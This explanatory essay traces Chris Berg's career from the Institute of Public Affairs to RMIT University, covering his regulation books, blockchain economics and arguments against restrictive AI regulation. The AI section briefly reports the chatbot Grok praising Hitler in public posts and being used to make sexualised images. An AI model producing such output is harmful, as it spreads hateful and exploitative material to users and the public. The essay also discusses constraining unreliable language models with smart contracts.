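# Chris Berg: from the Institute of Public Affairs to economics at RMIT University

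## Who is Chris Berg, and what did he do at the Institute of Public Affairs?

Chris Berg is an Australian writer and a professor of economics at RMIT University in Melbourne. After a first degree in history and politics at the University of Melbourne, he spent more than a decade at the Institute of Public Affairs (IPA), a free-market think tank in the same city. There he edited a magazine, wrote newspaper columns and published five books on regulation and liberty. He holds a doctorate in economics and finance from RMIT, co-founded the university's Blockchain Innovation Hub in 2017, and published a book on artificial intelligence in 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its profile *Chris Berg*, credits him with writing or co-writing 13 books.

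Berg writes as a classical liberal, in the political tradition that favours individual liberty, private property, free markets and limited government. In Australia the word "liberal" still usually carries that older meaning. In his 2015 survey, *Classical Liberalism in Australian Economics*, Berg concedes that the tradition has "an outsider status" among the country's economists and that a small number of institutions and individuals sustain it.

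His later academic work is in institutional economics, the study of how rules and organisations, such as firms, markets, contracts and governments, shape economic activity. Much of that field concerns transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep them. A company that hires a bookkeeper, for example, doesn't have to find and bargain with a new one every week. When these costs change, people may benefit from organising their dealings differently.

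The IPA dates from 1943, when a committee of Victorian business leaders set out to argue for free enterprise. C. D. Kemp, its first executive director, believed that the Labor Party and the trade unions meant to nationalise industry. In the 1970s and 1980s the institute took a more radical free-market line and argued for deregulation, privatisation and tax reform. By 2014 it had around four thousand members. *Reducing Red Tape in Australia*, its 2005 submission to a federal taskforce, describes the institute on the cover as "Australia's Leading Free Market Think Tank".

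### Posts and journalism

Chris Berg held several posts at the Institute of Public Affairs before becoming a senior fellow. SourceWatch's *Chris Berg*, which cites a profile consulted in August 2005, lists him as director of communications and editor of the *IPA Review*, the institute's magazine. In April 2009 he was a research fellow and still editor, according to the note under a column on broadband. The author's note in his 2012 book also calls him a research fellow, but by then he was a former editor of the magazine. He was a senior fellow by July 2015, when the New Zealand Initiative's *Chris Berg on Liberty, Equality and Democracy* (2015) introduced him to its readers. Biographical notes tend to reduce his years at the institute to that one job. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists him as a senior fellow from 2004 to 2017, and the International Center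 for Law & Economics also gives him more than a decade at that rank, but he held it for roughly the last five years of his time there at most.

Berg wrote early on about telecommunications and the internet. In 2005 he argued in the *Australian Financial Review* against splitting up Telstra, the dominant telephone company, and in *The Age* against regulating the internet. He later wrote a weekly column for *The Drum*, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's opinion site, and contributed regularly to *The Sunday Age*, according to Melbourne University Press' *Chris Berg*. (*The Age*, its Sunday edition and the *Financial Review* all belonged to the Fairfax group.) His columns also covered subjects outside economics. In April 2012, for example, he argued that no theory from medicine, philosophy or psychology could explain why alcohol was legal and marijuana was not.

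Berg stayed involved with the IPA after he left for RMIT. FEE's *Chris Berg*, a profile from an American free-market foundation, lists him as an adjunct fellow of the institute while he was a senior research fellow at the university. For two years he also hosted a weekly politics programme, the Institute of Public Affairs' *The Looking Forward Podcast* (2020), with Scott Hargreaves, then editor of the *IPA Review*. Its last weekly episode went out on 16 December 2020.

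### Why regulators grow

In his first book, *The Growth of Australia's Regulatory State: Ideology, Accountability and the Mega-Regulators* (2008), Berg argued that the Australian governments that floated the dollar, cut tariffs and sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s also re-regulated the economy on a large scale, for different purposes. He was disputing the common account that those governments had left the economy deregulated.

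The IPA had published much the same case in November 2007 in *Policy without Parliament*, a paper that too called three agencies mega-regulators. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) polices competition, the Australian Prudential Regulatory Authority (APRA) oversees the soundness of financial firms, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) handles company law and investor protection. Each covers a function across the whole economy, whereas older regulators each oversaw one industry.

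The paper begins by counting the pages of law passed by the federal Parliament, which rose from 358 in the two years after Federation in 1901 to 6,786 in 2006 alone. Changes of government made little difference, and the conservative government of John Howard legislated more than any before it. The paper says Parliament passed more than five times as many pages since 1980 as in the eight decades before, but the figures in its own table give about 3.4 times. The growth is large either way, and the IPA considered and rejected the idea that plainer drafting and wider spacing could account for most of it.

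The explanation comes largely from public choice theory, which applies the economist's assumption of self-interest to officials and politicians. Because an agency gets its money from Parliament rather than from sales, its managers benefit most from enlarging their budget. A wider jurisdiction makes this easier, because voters and firms find it harder to follow what a large agency does, change it, or move out of its reach. Australia had widened jurisdictions in two ways, by shifting powers from the states to the Commonwealth and by replacing industry regulators with economy-wide ones.

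Rules then multiply in two directions. In what the paper calls vertical expansion, firms look for ways around each new rule, and the regulator treats the avoidance as a gap in the law and asks for more rules to close it. Rules expand horizontally when a regulator extends them to neighbouring businesses, as when competition law reached digital services that its drafters had never imagined.

Economists use "regulatory capture" to describe how rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The IPA warned that accountability also suffers from "reverse regulatory capture", in which the regulator captures the legislature. Ministers depend on an agency's expertise, its formal independence gives its advice authority, and it often advises that it needs more power. Some agencies could also change the law without a vote in Parliament. ASIC, for example, had issued more than 380 class orders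 since 2002, each changing how company law applied. The paper's remedies were modest (clearer statutes, independent review, the removal of one rule for each new one), and the IPA admitted that none of them would shrink the state unless politicians decided to shrink it.

Staff numbers test the budget theory more closely than page counts do, because the theory is about what agencies want and page counts measure what Parliament does. After 1999, ASIC grew from 1,221 to 1,471 people and the ACCC from 359 to 596, but the ACCC had taken on new duties, including monitoring prices during the introduction of a goods and services tax. The strongest evidence is that the ACCC's staff stayed at the higher level after those price powers lapsed, as the theory would predict.

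In a newspaper column of January 2011, Berg again counted the pages of federal legislation, putting the previous year's output at 6,369 pages over 150 acts. *A short history of red tape and efforts to bust it* (2011), a reply on the Australian politics blog Club Troppo, accepted that law had proliferated but offered another cause, a long contest between Parliament and the courts. Its main example was migration law, and a second part covered tax law. This explanation accounts better for why particular statutes get longer than Berg's does, but less well for why agencies grow, so the two explanations can both be true.

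### Free speech, experts and a tax revolt

Berg's next book, *In Defence of Freedom of Speech* (Berg 2012), moved from agencies to rights. In the introduction, he contrasts the Athenian idea of free expression as a foundation of democracy with the Roman idea of it as a foundation of personal liberty. Berg argues that if free speech is an instrument of democracy, a government will sometimes find democratic reasons to silence people, such as stopping rich or loud voices from drowning out others. Those reasons can't justify silencing anyone if free speech is a right that individuals hold. He favours the Roman view and grounds the right in freedom of conscience, because he sees holding a belief and voicing it as a single freedom.

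The book's immediate targets included an official inquiry under the former judge Ray Finkelstein, which had proposed a regulator to enforce standards on newspapers and news websites. Another was section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act, under which a court had ruled against the newspaper columnist Andrew Bolt. The argument from conscience is strongest against punishing opinions. It less obviously covers commercial advertising or election spending, though Berg counts restrictions on both among the threats.

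In *Liberty, Equality & Democracy* (2015), Berg turned to laws that protect people from their own choices. Helen Darville, a sympathetic reviewer who then worked for a classical liberal politician, summarises his main argument in The Spectator's *For your own good* (2015). If people cannot be trusted to decide what to eat or when to drink, there is no reason to trust them to choose between political visions at an election. Berg adds that experts share everyone else's biases and that a government's mistakes do more damage than an individual's. He again criticises unaccountable agencies, attacking the "cult of independence", the habit of giving decisions to bodies outside voters' control. He is less critical of central banks, some of which have done better than politicians, and argues that an independent agency should be abandoned if it does not improve government.

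The same year, he and John Roskam, the IPA's executive director, published *Magna Carta: The Tax Revolt That Gave Us Liberty*. In *Magna Carta*, a column published before the book's release, Berg (2015) readily admits that the charter of 1215 was a failed peace treaty full of obscure feudal rules. Later generations misread it as a general limit on royal power, but he thinks the misreading did good because it linked resistance to taxes with political freedom in the English-speaking world. The book does not treat every tax as theft. In lines reproduced in Goodreads' *Magna Carta Quotes*, the complaint against King John is that his purposes were so far from his barons' wishes that they led to civil war.

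### The Libertarian Alternative and its critics

In May 2016, Melbourne University Press published Berg (2016), *The Libertarian Alternative*, which combined these strands into a political programme. The publisher's summary defines libertarianism as a philosophy that "pairs free market economics with social liberalism". Berg applies it to free trade, immigration, the environment, free speech and anti-terrorism law.

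Berg departs furthest from the Australian mainstream on immigration. He argues that if goods may cross borders freely, people should be able to live and sell their labour where they choose, and he rejects the claim that a welfare state makes this unaffordable. In a review that shares the title of Berg's book, *The Libertarian Alternative*, Stacey (2016) quotes his judgement that migration is "overwhelmingly positive for home and destination countries alike". But Berg opposes multiculturalism as a policy because it treats people as members of ethnic groups. He prefers a pluralism in which individuals differ under common laws. He wants government to finish the economic deregulation of the 1980s, including in areas as small as film classification and council rules for street parties. He calls his libertarianism moderate and leaves "ample room for a simple, non-intrusive welfare net".

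That moderation disappointed Stacey, an investment manager who had chaired a free-market think tank in Hong Kong. He could not tell whether it came from principle, preference or tactics. He thought a stateless society would be more consistent with Berg's premises.

The most searching criticism came from the left, in *Crying Freedom*, Richard King's long essay for the *Sydney Review of Books*. King found the book clear and coherent but disputed most of it. He objected first that Berg's definition of libertarianism left out libertarians such as Noam Chomsky, who regard private property as an obstacle to freedom. Berg did tell readers that he was using the word in its "most prominent and popular sense", which King accepted was the usual sense in Australia, so the omission narrowed the book but did not mislead readers.

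King's deeper objection is that markets as we know them could not exist without the state, which enforces property rights in the interests of those who own most of the property. Berg could accept the first point, since he is not an anarchist and wants secure property rights. He answers the second by arguing that regulation hurts people at the bottom. When workers lose their jobs and fall through the cracks, he blames "rules which prevent entrepreneurs from repairing the economy". His case for open borders also defends the poor against a privilege of the rich world, and King gives him credit for it.

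Berg has a weaker answer on the 2008 financial crisis. King complains that Berg compares business start-ups in 2003–04 and 2012–13 without mentioning the crisis in between, and that he does not discuss multinational tax avoidance. Berg's remark that economic crises "have always been with us" does not explain this one. He had written about it a year earlier in *Classical Liberalism in Australian Economics*, but mainly about the dispute over stimulus spending. That work also offers little to readers who think loose financial rules caused the crash.

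Berg's replies on climate and inequality are mixed. He writes that libertarianism cannot settle whether humans are changing the climate, and that policy should allow for the limits of our knowledge. That is reasonable, but uncertainty about a harm can be a reason to do more as well as less. On inequality, he argues that we should focus more on what the poor can consume than on the fortunes of the rich, because a little extra income does far more for a poor person. But the greater value of extra income to the poor is also the standard argument for redistribution. To resist that argument, Berg would have to show that taxing the rich would cost the poor more in lost growth than they gained, and he does not show this in the passages King quotes.

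King's last complaint is about Berg's associations. Berg rejected the label "conservative", yet the IPA sold Bolt's book through its website, and two former IPA staff, Tim Wilson and James Paterson, had just entered Parliament for the Liberal Party. Berg himself gave the introductory remarks when Tony Abbott, then leader of the opposition, promised an IPA audience in August 2012 that he would repeal section 18C in its existing form (Samuel, 2012, *Video of Tony Abbott's speech about freedom of speech*). The IPA also published the free speech book jointly with the Mannkal Economic Education Foundation of Western Australia.

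Berg was not a party spokesman. Abbott dropped the promise on 18C once in government, and by 2016 Berg disagreed with the Liberals on immigration, the war on terror, same-sex marriage and free speech. He had written that libertarians and cultural conservatives had a lasting alliance in Australian free-market institutions. In the final weekly episode of the Institute of Public Affairs podcast, he and Hargreaves asked whether that alliance could be rebuilt or whether the libertarians would stay isolated.

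## What did he build and study at RMIT University?

Berg studied for his doctorate at RMIT University while still at the IPA, and RMIT awarded it in 2017, the year he left the institute. His thesis, *Safety and Soundness: An Economic History of Prudential Bank Regulation in Australia, 1893–2008*, covers the rules meant to keep banks solvent. It begins in 1893, when many banks in the Australian colonies closed, and ends with the global financial crisis. FEE's profile describes it as the first comprehensive history of the subject, and RMIT gave it a prize for research excellence.

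The topic suited Berg, who had spent years writing about regulators. Australian parties had long fought over it. Ben Chifley's Labor government tried to nationalise the private banks in 1947, four years after the IPA's founders began warning of such plans. When Berg discussed this history on a podcast, his hosts at the Robert Menzies Institute called banks the central issue in the clash over government involvement in the economy.

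RMIT employed him in 2017 as a postdoctoral fellow, according to The Conversation, and later as a senior and then a principal research fellow. He appears as an associate professor in a notice of October 2023 and as a professor in a submission dated 12 December 2023, so he probably became a professor late that year.

### The Blockchain Innovation Hub

A blockchain is a digital record that many computers keep in agreement without a central record-keeper. The best-known example records payments in the digital currency Bitcoin. On 6 September 2017 RMIT announced a centre to study blockchain's economic, cultural and social effects. Glanz (2017), in *World's first research centre on social science of blockchain*, named the economist Jason Potts as the centre's leader and did not mention Berg.

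According to his profiles, Berg co-founded the Hub and co-directed it until 2024, but he did not co-direct it from the start. In June 2019 RMIT still described Potts as the leader and Berg as a senior research fellow. Berg was co-director by early 2020, when RMIT announced a $6 million investment in the Hub. The money paid for a Blockchain Business Lab, which brought together researchers in business, law, economics and sociology.

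Slides from a 2018 talk by Berg show a staff of nine, and four colleagues matter most for his own work. Potts came from evolutionary economics, which studies how new ways of doing things spread and displace old ones. Sinclair Davidson, another RMIT economist, worked on trust and property rights. According to Campus Morning Mail's *RMIT goes big on blockchain benefits*, he told a conference that blockchains could help poor people who have no recognised title to their property. Darcy Allen, who studies entrepreneurship and regulatory reform, has edited the *IPA Review*, as Berg did. He was the Hub's deputy director from 2022 to 2024, according to RMIT's *Darcy Allen*. Aaron Lane, who has legal training, wrote *Cryptodemocracy* (2019) with Allen and Berg. The book is about how blockchains might change voting.

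The Hub also taught, and in 2018 RMIT launched what it called the first short course on blockchain strategy at an Australian university. Berg (2018) presented one of the Hub's more unusual projects, JournalCoin, to university librarians in *Blockchains as a tool to govern the creation of knowledge*. Academics usually review papers for journals without pay, and publishers then charge universities to read the published papers. Berg proposed that subscribers pay in a digital token, which the journal would pass on to reviewers, with rewards for fast and useful reviews.

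The Hub also advised the federal government. Berg sat on the advisory committee and then the steering committee of the government's National Blockchain Roadmap between 2019 and 2022. According to Trinity College's *Professor Chris Berg*, he co-chaired the working group on identity and credentials and has appeared before more than twenty government and parliamentary inquiries. RMIT had set up the Hub to "take advantage of the global blockchain revolution" and to work with industry, so its researchers were promoting the technology as well as studying it.

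From 2020 RMIT planned a larger grouping, Digital3, combining the Hub with centres for cyber security, data analytics, human rights, and work and organisations. Berg's later biography says he co-founded and directed it. RMIT's *Meet the team* names Frank Kennedy as director and lists Berg among those leading research, advising on policy and building courses. Both accounts could be true if Berg became director later.

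Berg's and Allen's posts at the Hub ended in 2024. Berg's RMIT profile lists artificial intelligence among his research interests but no longer lists blockchain. At least five of the eight doctoral and master's projects listed there still concern blockchains or digital assets, including one dated January 2026.

### How the theory works

Berg, Davidson and Potts treated blockchains as a new kind of economic institution, alongside firms, markets and governments, and called this approach institutional cryptoeconomics. The argument starts with ledgers, the records of who owns what and who has agreed to what. *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism* (Davidson, de Filippi and Potts, 2018) points out that commerce depends on such records. For example, a buyer won't pay for a house unless the seller can show a title to it.

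People also have to trust the ledger, and until recently this meant relying on a strong central keeper, such as a land registry, a bank or a large company. This is expensive because the keeper needs staff and procedures, and if nobody can replace it, it can charge more than the service costs. Davidson and colleagues cite public choice theory here, on which the IPA also based its account of why regulators grow.

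Davidson, Potts and Mikayla Novak, another economist at the Hub, tried to measure this cost by estimating how much of each occupation's time goes into upholding trust. Their estimate was about 35 per cent of US employment. The figure, which Berg, Davidson and Potts (2020) cite in *Proof of Work as a Three-Sided Market*, depends heavily on how much of a manager's or an accountant's day one counts as upholding trust.

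A blockchain produces an agreed record in another way. In Bitcoin, computer operators called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. About every ten minutes, one of them solves it, adds a block of recent transactions and receives new bitcoin as a reward. The other computers reject any block that spends the same coin twice, so a miner who cheats this way wastes electricity and gets no reward.

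To explain why this might change the size of firms, Berg and his colleagues drew on the work of two Nobel laureates. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because of the transaction costs of using markets. Oliver Williamson traced many of those costs to opportunism, or self-interest pursued with guile. The danger is greatest when someone has invested in equipment worth little outside one deal, because the other side can then demand better terms. A firm may avoid the problem by buying its supplier, but it then faces agency costs, the losses and monitoring expenses that arise when one party acts on another's behalf.

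*Proof of Work as a Three-Sided Market* puts the choice into symbols. Let *k* be the loss a trader risks from the other side's opportunism, and *s* the cost of safeguards against it. A deal doesn't go ahead if *k* + *s* exceeds the gains from trade. Berg and colleagues argue that a blockchain brings *k* close to zero, because miners bear the cost of making cheating impractical. An ordinary improvement in record-keeping would lower *s* instead. The market has three sides because buyers, sellers and miners must all be satisfied.

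This makes the saving look larger than it is. Miners work only if someone pays them, through transaction fees or new coins that dilute the value of existing ones. In January 2020 the reward was 12.5 new bitcoin a block, or about 1,800 a day. A blockchain is therefore cheaper only if a deal's share of these payments is less than the cost of the safeguards the blockchain replaces.

In an invented example, a Melbourne roaster would pay $10,000 for beans from a particular Ethiopian cooperative, which would accept $9,400, so together they would gain $600 from trading. The roaster can't tell by looking where the beans come from. A certification company offers to track the shipment for $700, which is more than the $600 gain. The roaster could buy a farm instead, but would then have to pay someone to watch the manager.

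Now suppose the cooperative, the exporter, the shipping line and the port each add a signed entry to a blockchain, at a total cost of $200. None of them can secretly change an entry afterwards. A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, pays the cooperative when the port records the shipment's arrival. The trade goes ahead with $400 left to share, and the roaster needs neither the certifier nor the farm.

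If many traders made the same choice, independent businesses would take over work that large companies do now. In a September 2017 opinion piece for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, Berg, Davidson and Potts predicted the eclipse of the large public company in "many, if not most, industries".

### The books and articles of 2018 to 2020

The three economists developed the theory at length in *Understanding the Blockchain Economy*, which Edward Elgar published in 2019. They argue that economists shouldn't treat the cost of trust as fixed, because it depends on the tools a society has for producing trust. In the preface they compare themselves, with some irony, to Adam Smith, who saw the importance of the division of labour when factories were still rare.

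Michael Munger of Duke University reviewed the book favourably for the Independent Institute, though he found the comparison "rather arrogant". The book also compares blockchains to the business corporation, which spread because it solved the problems of raising large amounts of capital and monitoring complex contracts. Munger accepted that comparison but preferred to compare blockchains to derivatives, financial contracts that let people trade one aspect of an asset, such as a change in its price, without trading the asset itself. He wrote that if Berg and his co-authors were right that trust was now the main obstacle to trade, blockchains would spread as corporations had, and smart contracts could replace managers. His argument depends on that condition, since a firm may be large because its machines are expensive or its staff need to work closely together, and a better ledger would not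 change either.

In *Blockchain and the evolution of institutional technologies* (*Research Policy*, 2020), Allen, Berg and colleagues moved from studying single deals to studying how institutions change over time. They used a replicator model from evolutionary theory, in which an institutional form becomes more common when it does better than the average of its rivals. Blockchains make it cheaper to try new rules for trading and organising, so more forms enter the competition. They concluded that governments should treat blockchain policy as a kind of innovation policy and leave room for such experiments.

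Berg, Davidson and Potts drew a bolder political conclusion in *Capitalism after Satoshi*, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Governments built much of twentieth-century economic policy to control market power and large corporate hierarchies. The three men argued that if blockchains flatten firms and remove intermediaries, part of the reason for those policies disappears. Berg, who had asked politicians to cut regulation while at the IPA, now expected blockchains to make some of it unnecessary, but only if his prediction about firms came true. The article appeared in a special issue on blockchain policy that the three men edited, as Emerald's *Table of contents* shows.

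Berg also wrote about individual liberty in these years. In *The Classical Liberal Case for Privacy* (2018), he asks how a free society should protect privacy when governments and companies collect so much information. He looks for answers in individual rights, property, the rule of law and the new tools that entrepreneurs devise, such as encryption. The book extends his earlier defence of free speech as an individual right.

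In *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020), Berg, Allen and Davidson argue that people can use technology to take back freedoms without waiting for the state to return them. Cryptocurrencies compete with national money, smart contracts with courts, and anonymous identification with official identification. *The Libertarian Alternative* (2016) had instead proposed a programme for governments to carry out.

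### What a blockchain cannot check

In the coffee example, someone at the cooperative still has to enter the origin of the beans, and the blockchain will preserve the entry even if it is false. *Is Blockchain Hype, Revolutionary, or Both?* (2018), an essay from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, identifies this step between humans and machines as the technology's weakest link, because error and corruption can enter there. The same problem affects Davidson's hopes for land titles, since an official still has to decide who owns a field, and the blockchain will record a decision bought with a bribe.

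In a related criticism, the economist Massimiliano Vatiero called the idea of a blockchain as a "trust machine" naive. Berg and his colleagues replied that the criticism might be fair if nobody could explain how a blockchain produced trust, and offered their account of *k* and *s* as the explanation. They agreed with Vatiero that some intermediaries and outside enforcement would remain. A smart contract, they wrote, prevents only the kinds of opportunism that its code can rule out, such as failing to pay, and can't provide for every event that might upset an agreement. They also left open whether a blockchain stays safe if a few large groups come to dominate mining.

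These concessions make the theory more credible, but they don't solve the problem of false entries. A defender could add that signed entries show who lied, which would deter a cooperative that hopes to sell again next year. The roaster may still want someone to inspect the sacks. If the inspector charges $450, the total cost rises to $650 and the trade fails again. The theory is stronger for things that exist only on the blockchain, such as bitcoin, because there is no physical object that could differ from the record.

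Even there, people sometimes overrule the record. Davidson and colleagues gave The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain, as an example of the new kind of organisation. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about a third of the money. Most of the Ethereum network then adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one. Davidson and colleagues consider this freedom to split off a strength because it lets dissenters leave. But the episode also showed that investors relied on the judgement of Ethereum's developers and users as well as on code.

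In his 2018 talk, Berg acknowledged that blockchain was slow, expensive, hard to scale and unpleasant to use, and noted the complaint that better databases already existed. Two large projects later failed in areas where, according to the theory, blockchain had the most promise. In November 2022 the Australian Securities Exchange abandoned its plan to replace its settlement system with a blockchain-based one and wrote off about $250 million. In the same month, the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, a blockchain platform for tracking cargo, because too few companies in the industry would work together on it.

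Adoption has gone further in finance. By late 2025 more than US$300 billion in stablecoins was in circulation. These are digital tokens that companies issue and promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. They are a real, large-scale use of blockchains, but they bring back a central intermediary, because holders have to trust the issuing company to keep enough reserves. The large exchanges through which many people hold their cryptocurrency are also central intermediaries. When one of them, FTX, collapsed in 2022, its customers lost access to billions of dollars.

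Economists had made a similar prediction in the late 1980s, when Thomas Malone and his colleagues argued that cheaper information technology would move business from large firms to markets. The change they expected in corporate organisation did not happen. Ungureanu (2026) observes that visions of blockchain spread long before the technology matures and encourage people to imagine alternative institutions. That describes much of the Hub's work fairly well. In 2017 Berg, Davidson and Potts predicted the eclipse of large shareholder-owned companies but set no date for it. In 2026 those companies still dominate most major industries.

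## What does he argue about artificial intelligence and its regulation?

Berg and his RMIT colleagues turned to generative AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to instructions. Berg has since argued that users and firms will learn to manage its faults, and that governments should be slow to restrict it.

### Language models inside the firm

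Two working papers from that year applied the Hub's theory of firms to large language models, which power chatbots and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. One was *Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs*, by Potts, Allen, Berg and Nataliya Ilyushina.

Standard agency theory suggests how this could happen. An employer who asks a junior analyst for a market report can't see how hard the analyst worked. She can pay a supervisor, offer a bonus or accept a poorer report, and each option leaves her worse off. A language model has no career or free time to protect, so using one for the draft removes the part of that loss caused by conflicting interests. The employer still has to check the draft, because the model can make mistakes.

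Berg, Davidson and Potts took up that unreliability in the second paper. According to Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain 'chaotic robots'*, they argue that language models are "chaotic robots", too unpredictable to control anything that needs security, even an email account. They propose wrapping the model in blockchain-based smart contracts that fix what it may and may not do.

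Suppose a small firm lets a model read its email and pay its invoices. A smart contract holds the money and releases it only if the payee is on an approved list and the sum is under $500. If the model misreads a message and tries to send $5,000 to a stranger, the payment fails. The contract limits the damage the model can do without making the model more reliable. Users write the rules, and different groups can write different ones. Berg and his colleagues prefer this to a regulator because, they say, "there is no hierarchical power without discretion".

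However, an ordinary bank limit would stop the same payment. A blockchain adds something only when the parties don't trust whoever runs the software, because it prevents any of them from quietly changing the rule. Code can check a sum or an address, but not whether an email gives a customer bad legal advice. The wrapper also protects people from their own models, but not from someone who wants to do harm with a model, since that person won't use a wrapper.

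### Precaution, error and bias

In *Submission of RMIT Researchers*, Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) made the argument to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry in December 2023. They responded to four common worries about generative AI: false statements, bias, lost jobs and weak competition.

Berg and his co-authors begin with the precautionary principle, the view that a new technology should stay restricted until people understand its risks. They argue that it gives too much weight to harms people can already see and too little to benefits that have yet to arrive. Delay does cause harm that is easy to miss, because nobody can point to the patient or business that a missing tool would have helped. But the critics they have in mind weren't worried only about visible harms. They cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and one of the main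 fears expressed in it was losing control of those systems, which nobody had yet seen happen. When the harms and the benefits are both in the future, much depends on whether a society can undo the mistake of restricting a technology too much or the mistake of restricting it too little.

Allen and colleagues argued that critics of language models' false statements, or "hallucinations", misunderstand what the technology is for. A language model predicts text rather than finding information as a search engine does, and the variability that makes it creative also makes it unreliable. Allen and colleagues wanted users to check its output and welcomed the growing scepticism about it.

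Their answer on bias was more original. They thought the useful question was "biased compared to what?", because no model will be free of bias. Models absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of the models' answers, which may remove some biases and add those of the raters. If a hiring model wrongly rejects 8 per cent of good applicants from some group and the recruiter it replaces rejects 12 per cent, a ban on the model would hurt that group.

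They left the comparison to users, who would decide how much bias to tolerate and correct. In hiring, however, the user is the employer, who chooses the tool. The result affects the applicant, who may not know that a model was involved.

An Australian Senate committee on adopting AI heard similar concerns in 2024. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's report, quotes Allen, Berg and Lane on how bias gets into models and why models hallucinate. The committee used their explanation in a survey of AI's risks but did not take up their conclusion. The chapter's next paragraph covers proposals to use AI in deciding who gets disability funding. Disability groups feared that systems built around statistical norms would misjudge people who don't fit them.

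Users also need information to make the comparison, and the committee had trouble getting it. Amazon told the senators that it did not disclose specific sources of its training data. In a Stanford transparency index from May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. The companies were least open about data. "Compared to what?" is a good test of a model, but an outside body may have to make developers supply the evidence needed to apply it.

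### Should governments license AI models?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Congress that governments license the building of AI models. Allen and colleagues warned that this risked "regulatory lock-in and capture". Licensing could concentrate power in a few firms and push the market towards closed models, which their owners keep private, and away from open-source ones that anyone can download and adapt. They also thought the technology was too new for lawmakers to know what they were regulating.

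The mechanism is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over millions of customers, while a university group that gives its model away cannot. The licensing agency would also need technical staff, who would mostly come from the firms it licensed and might later return to them. An industry leader's request for licences is a reason for suspicion but does not prove a motive. The submission gives no example of an industry where licensing had this effect, so it shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

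The best case for licensing is that a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the company, so the company would not pay for it. Lawsuits after the event can't correct this, but a licence can make the precaution a condition of building or releasing the model. Governments license banks partly because a bank's failure hurts people beyond its shareholders, and Berg wrote his doctoral thesis on that system.

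A licence covering only the few most powerful models would meet much of his objection, because it would leave most small developers alone. But a very capable open model would still fall above any sensible threshold, and its developer can't control what people do with copies. Agencies also tend to widen their jurisdiction, as the IPA had argued about the mega-regulators, so supporters of licensing have to explain what would keep the threshold where Parliament set it.

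Australia has not taken up the idea. In September 2024 the federal government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The Senate committee supported this in November and recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy. It wanted the list of such uses to include general-purpose models, so the law would have covered large language models whatever their purpose. These proposals would have imposed duties rather than licences, so the warning about capture applies less strongly to them, although compliance costs would still burden small firms more.

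According to the Parliament of Australia, the government had by then accepted that existing laws did not deal adequately with the known risks. But its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the separate guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators. The plan also announced an AI Safety Institute, with just under $30 million, to test models and advise on emerging risks. On legislation, the plan was much closer to what Berg had asked for than to what the committee had.

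### Who is responsible for what a model produces?

Relying on existing law leaves open the question of who should be held responsible. Berg addressed this in July 2025 as an expert witness for X, Elon Musk's social media company, in a dispute with the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. In March 2024, the regulator had sent X a notice asking about terrorist and violent extremist material, among other topics. Berg told the tribunal that the intent that makes material terrorist lies with the person who prompts a model, not with the model. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology who gave evidence for the regulator, disagreed, saying that generative AI could play a part in producing such material.

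Berg reasonably says that a language model has no political cause. A novelist and a recruiter for a terrorist group might ask for the same speech, and only their purposes would differ. But developers are involved as well as users. They choose the training data and instructions that shape every answer, and a model may produce extremist text that its user did not ask for. In the same month, Grok, the chatbot offered on X, had praised Hitler in public posts after a change to its instructions.

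The tribunal decided the case on a different point. According to eSafety, the main issue was whether the Commissioner could ask such questions at all. The tribunal found that she could, as long as she framed them by reference to the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations.

Other rules already apply to the companies, whatever a user intends. When people used Grok to make sexualised images, eSafety pointed out that X and Grok had to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) records that in January 2026 the agency began investigating whether xAI, Grok's developer, had complied with a binding industry standard. Such a standard works like product safety law, which requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse whether or not they meant harm.

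The same document shows that open models can be regulated without licences. After discussions with the regulator, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, changed its terms. The terms now state that people who upload powerful models must take steps to prevent child abuse and pro-terror material.

### Productivity and the human in the loop

Berg's case for regulatory restraint depends on AI having large benefits, since delaying it would otherwise matter little. In August 2025 he appeared on the Economics Explored podcast with John Humphreys, chief economist of the Australian Taxpayers' Alliance. According to the summary of the episode, *AI's Economic Disruption*, Berg compared AI to a new industrial revolution and said that tools such as ChatGPT could raise white-collar productivity by up to 40 per cent. He urged governments not to regulate, so that those gains would not be lost.

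Two well-known experiments from 2023 each reported a figure of 40 per cent, one for time saved and the other for quality. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and found that those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that Boston Consulting Group consultants with AI finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 per cent better.

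The researchers in the consulting study also set a business problem that they chose because it was beyond the model's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without. Allen and colleagues had cited the study in 2023 as evidence of "across-the-board productivity gains", but the harm from trusting the tool on this problem supports their submission's advice about scepticism better than its summary of the results.

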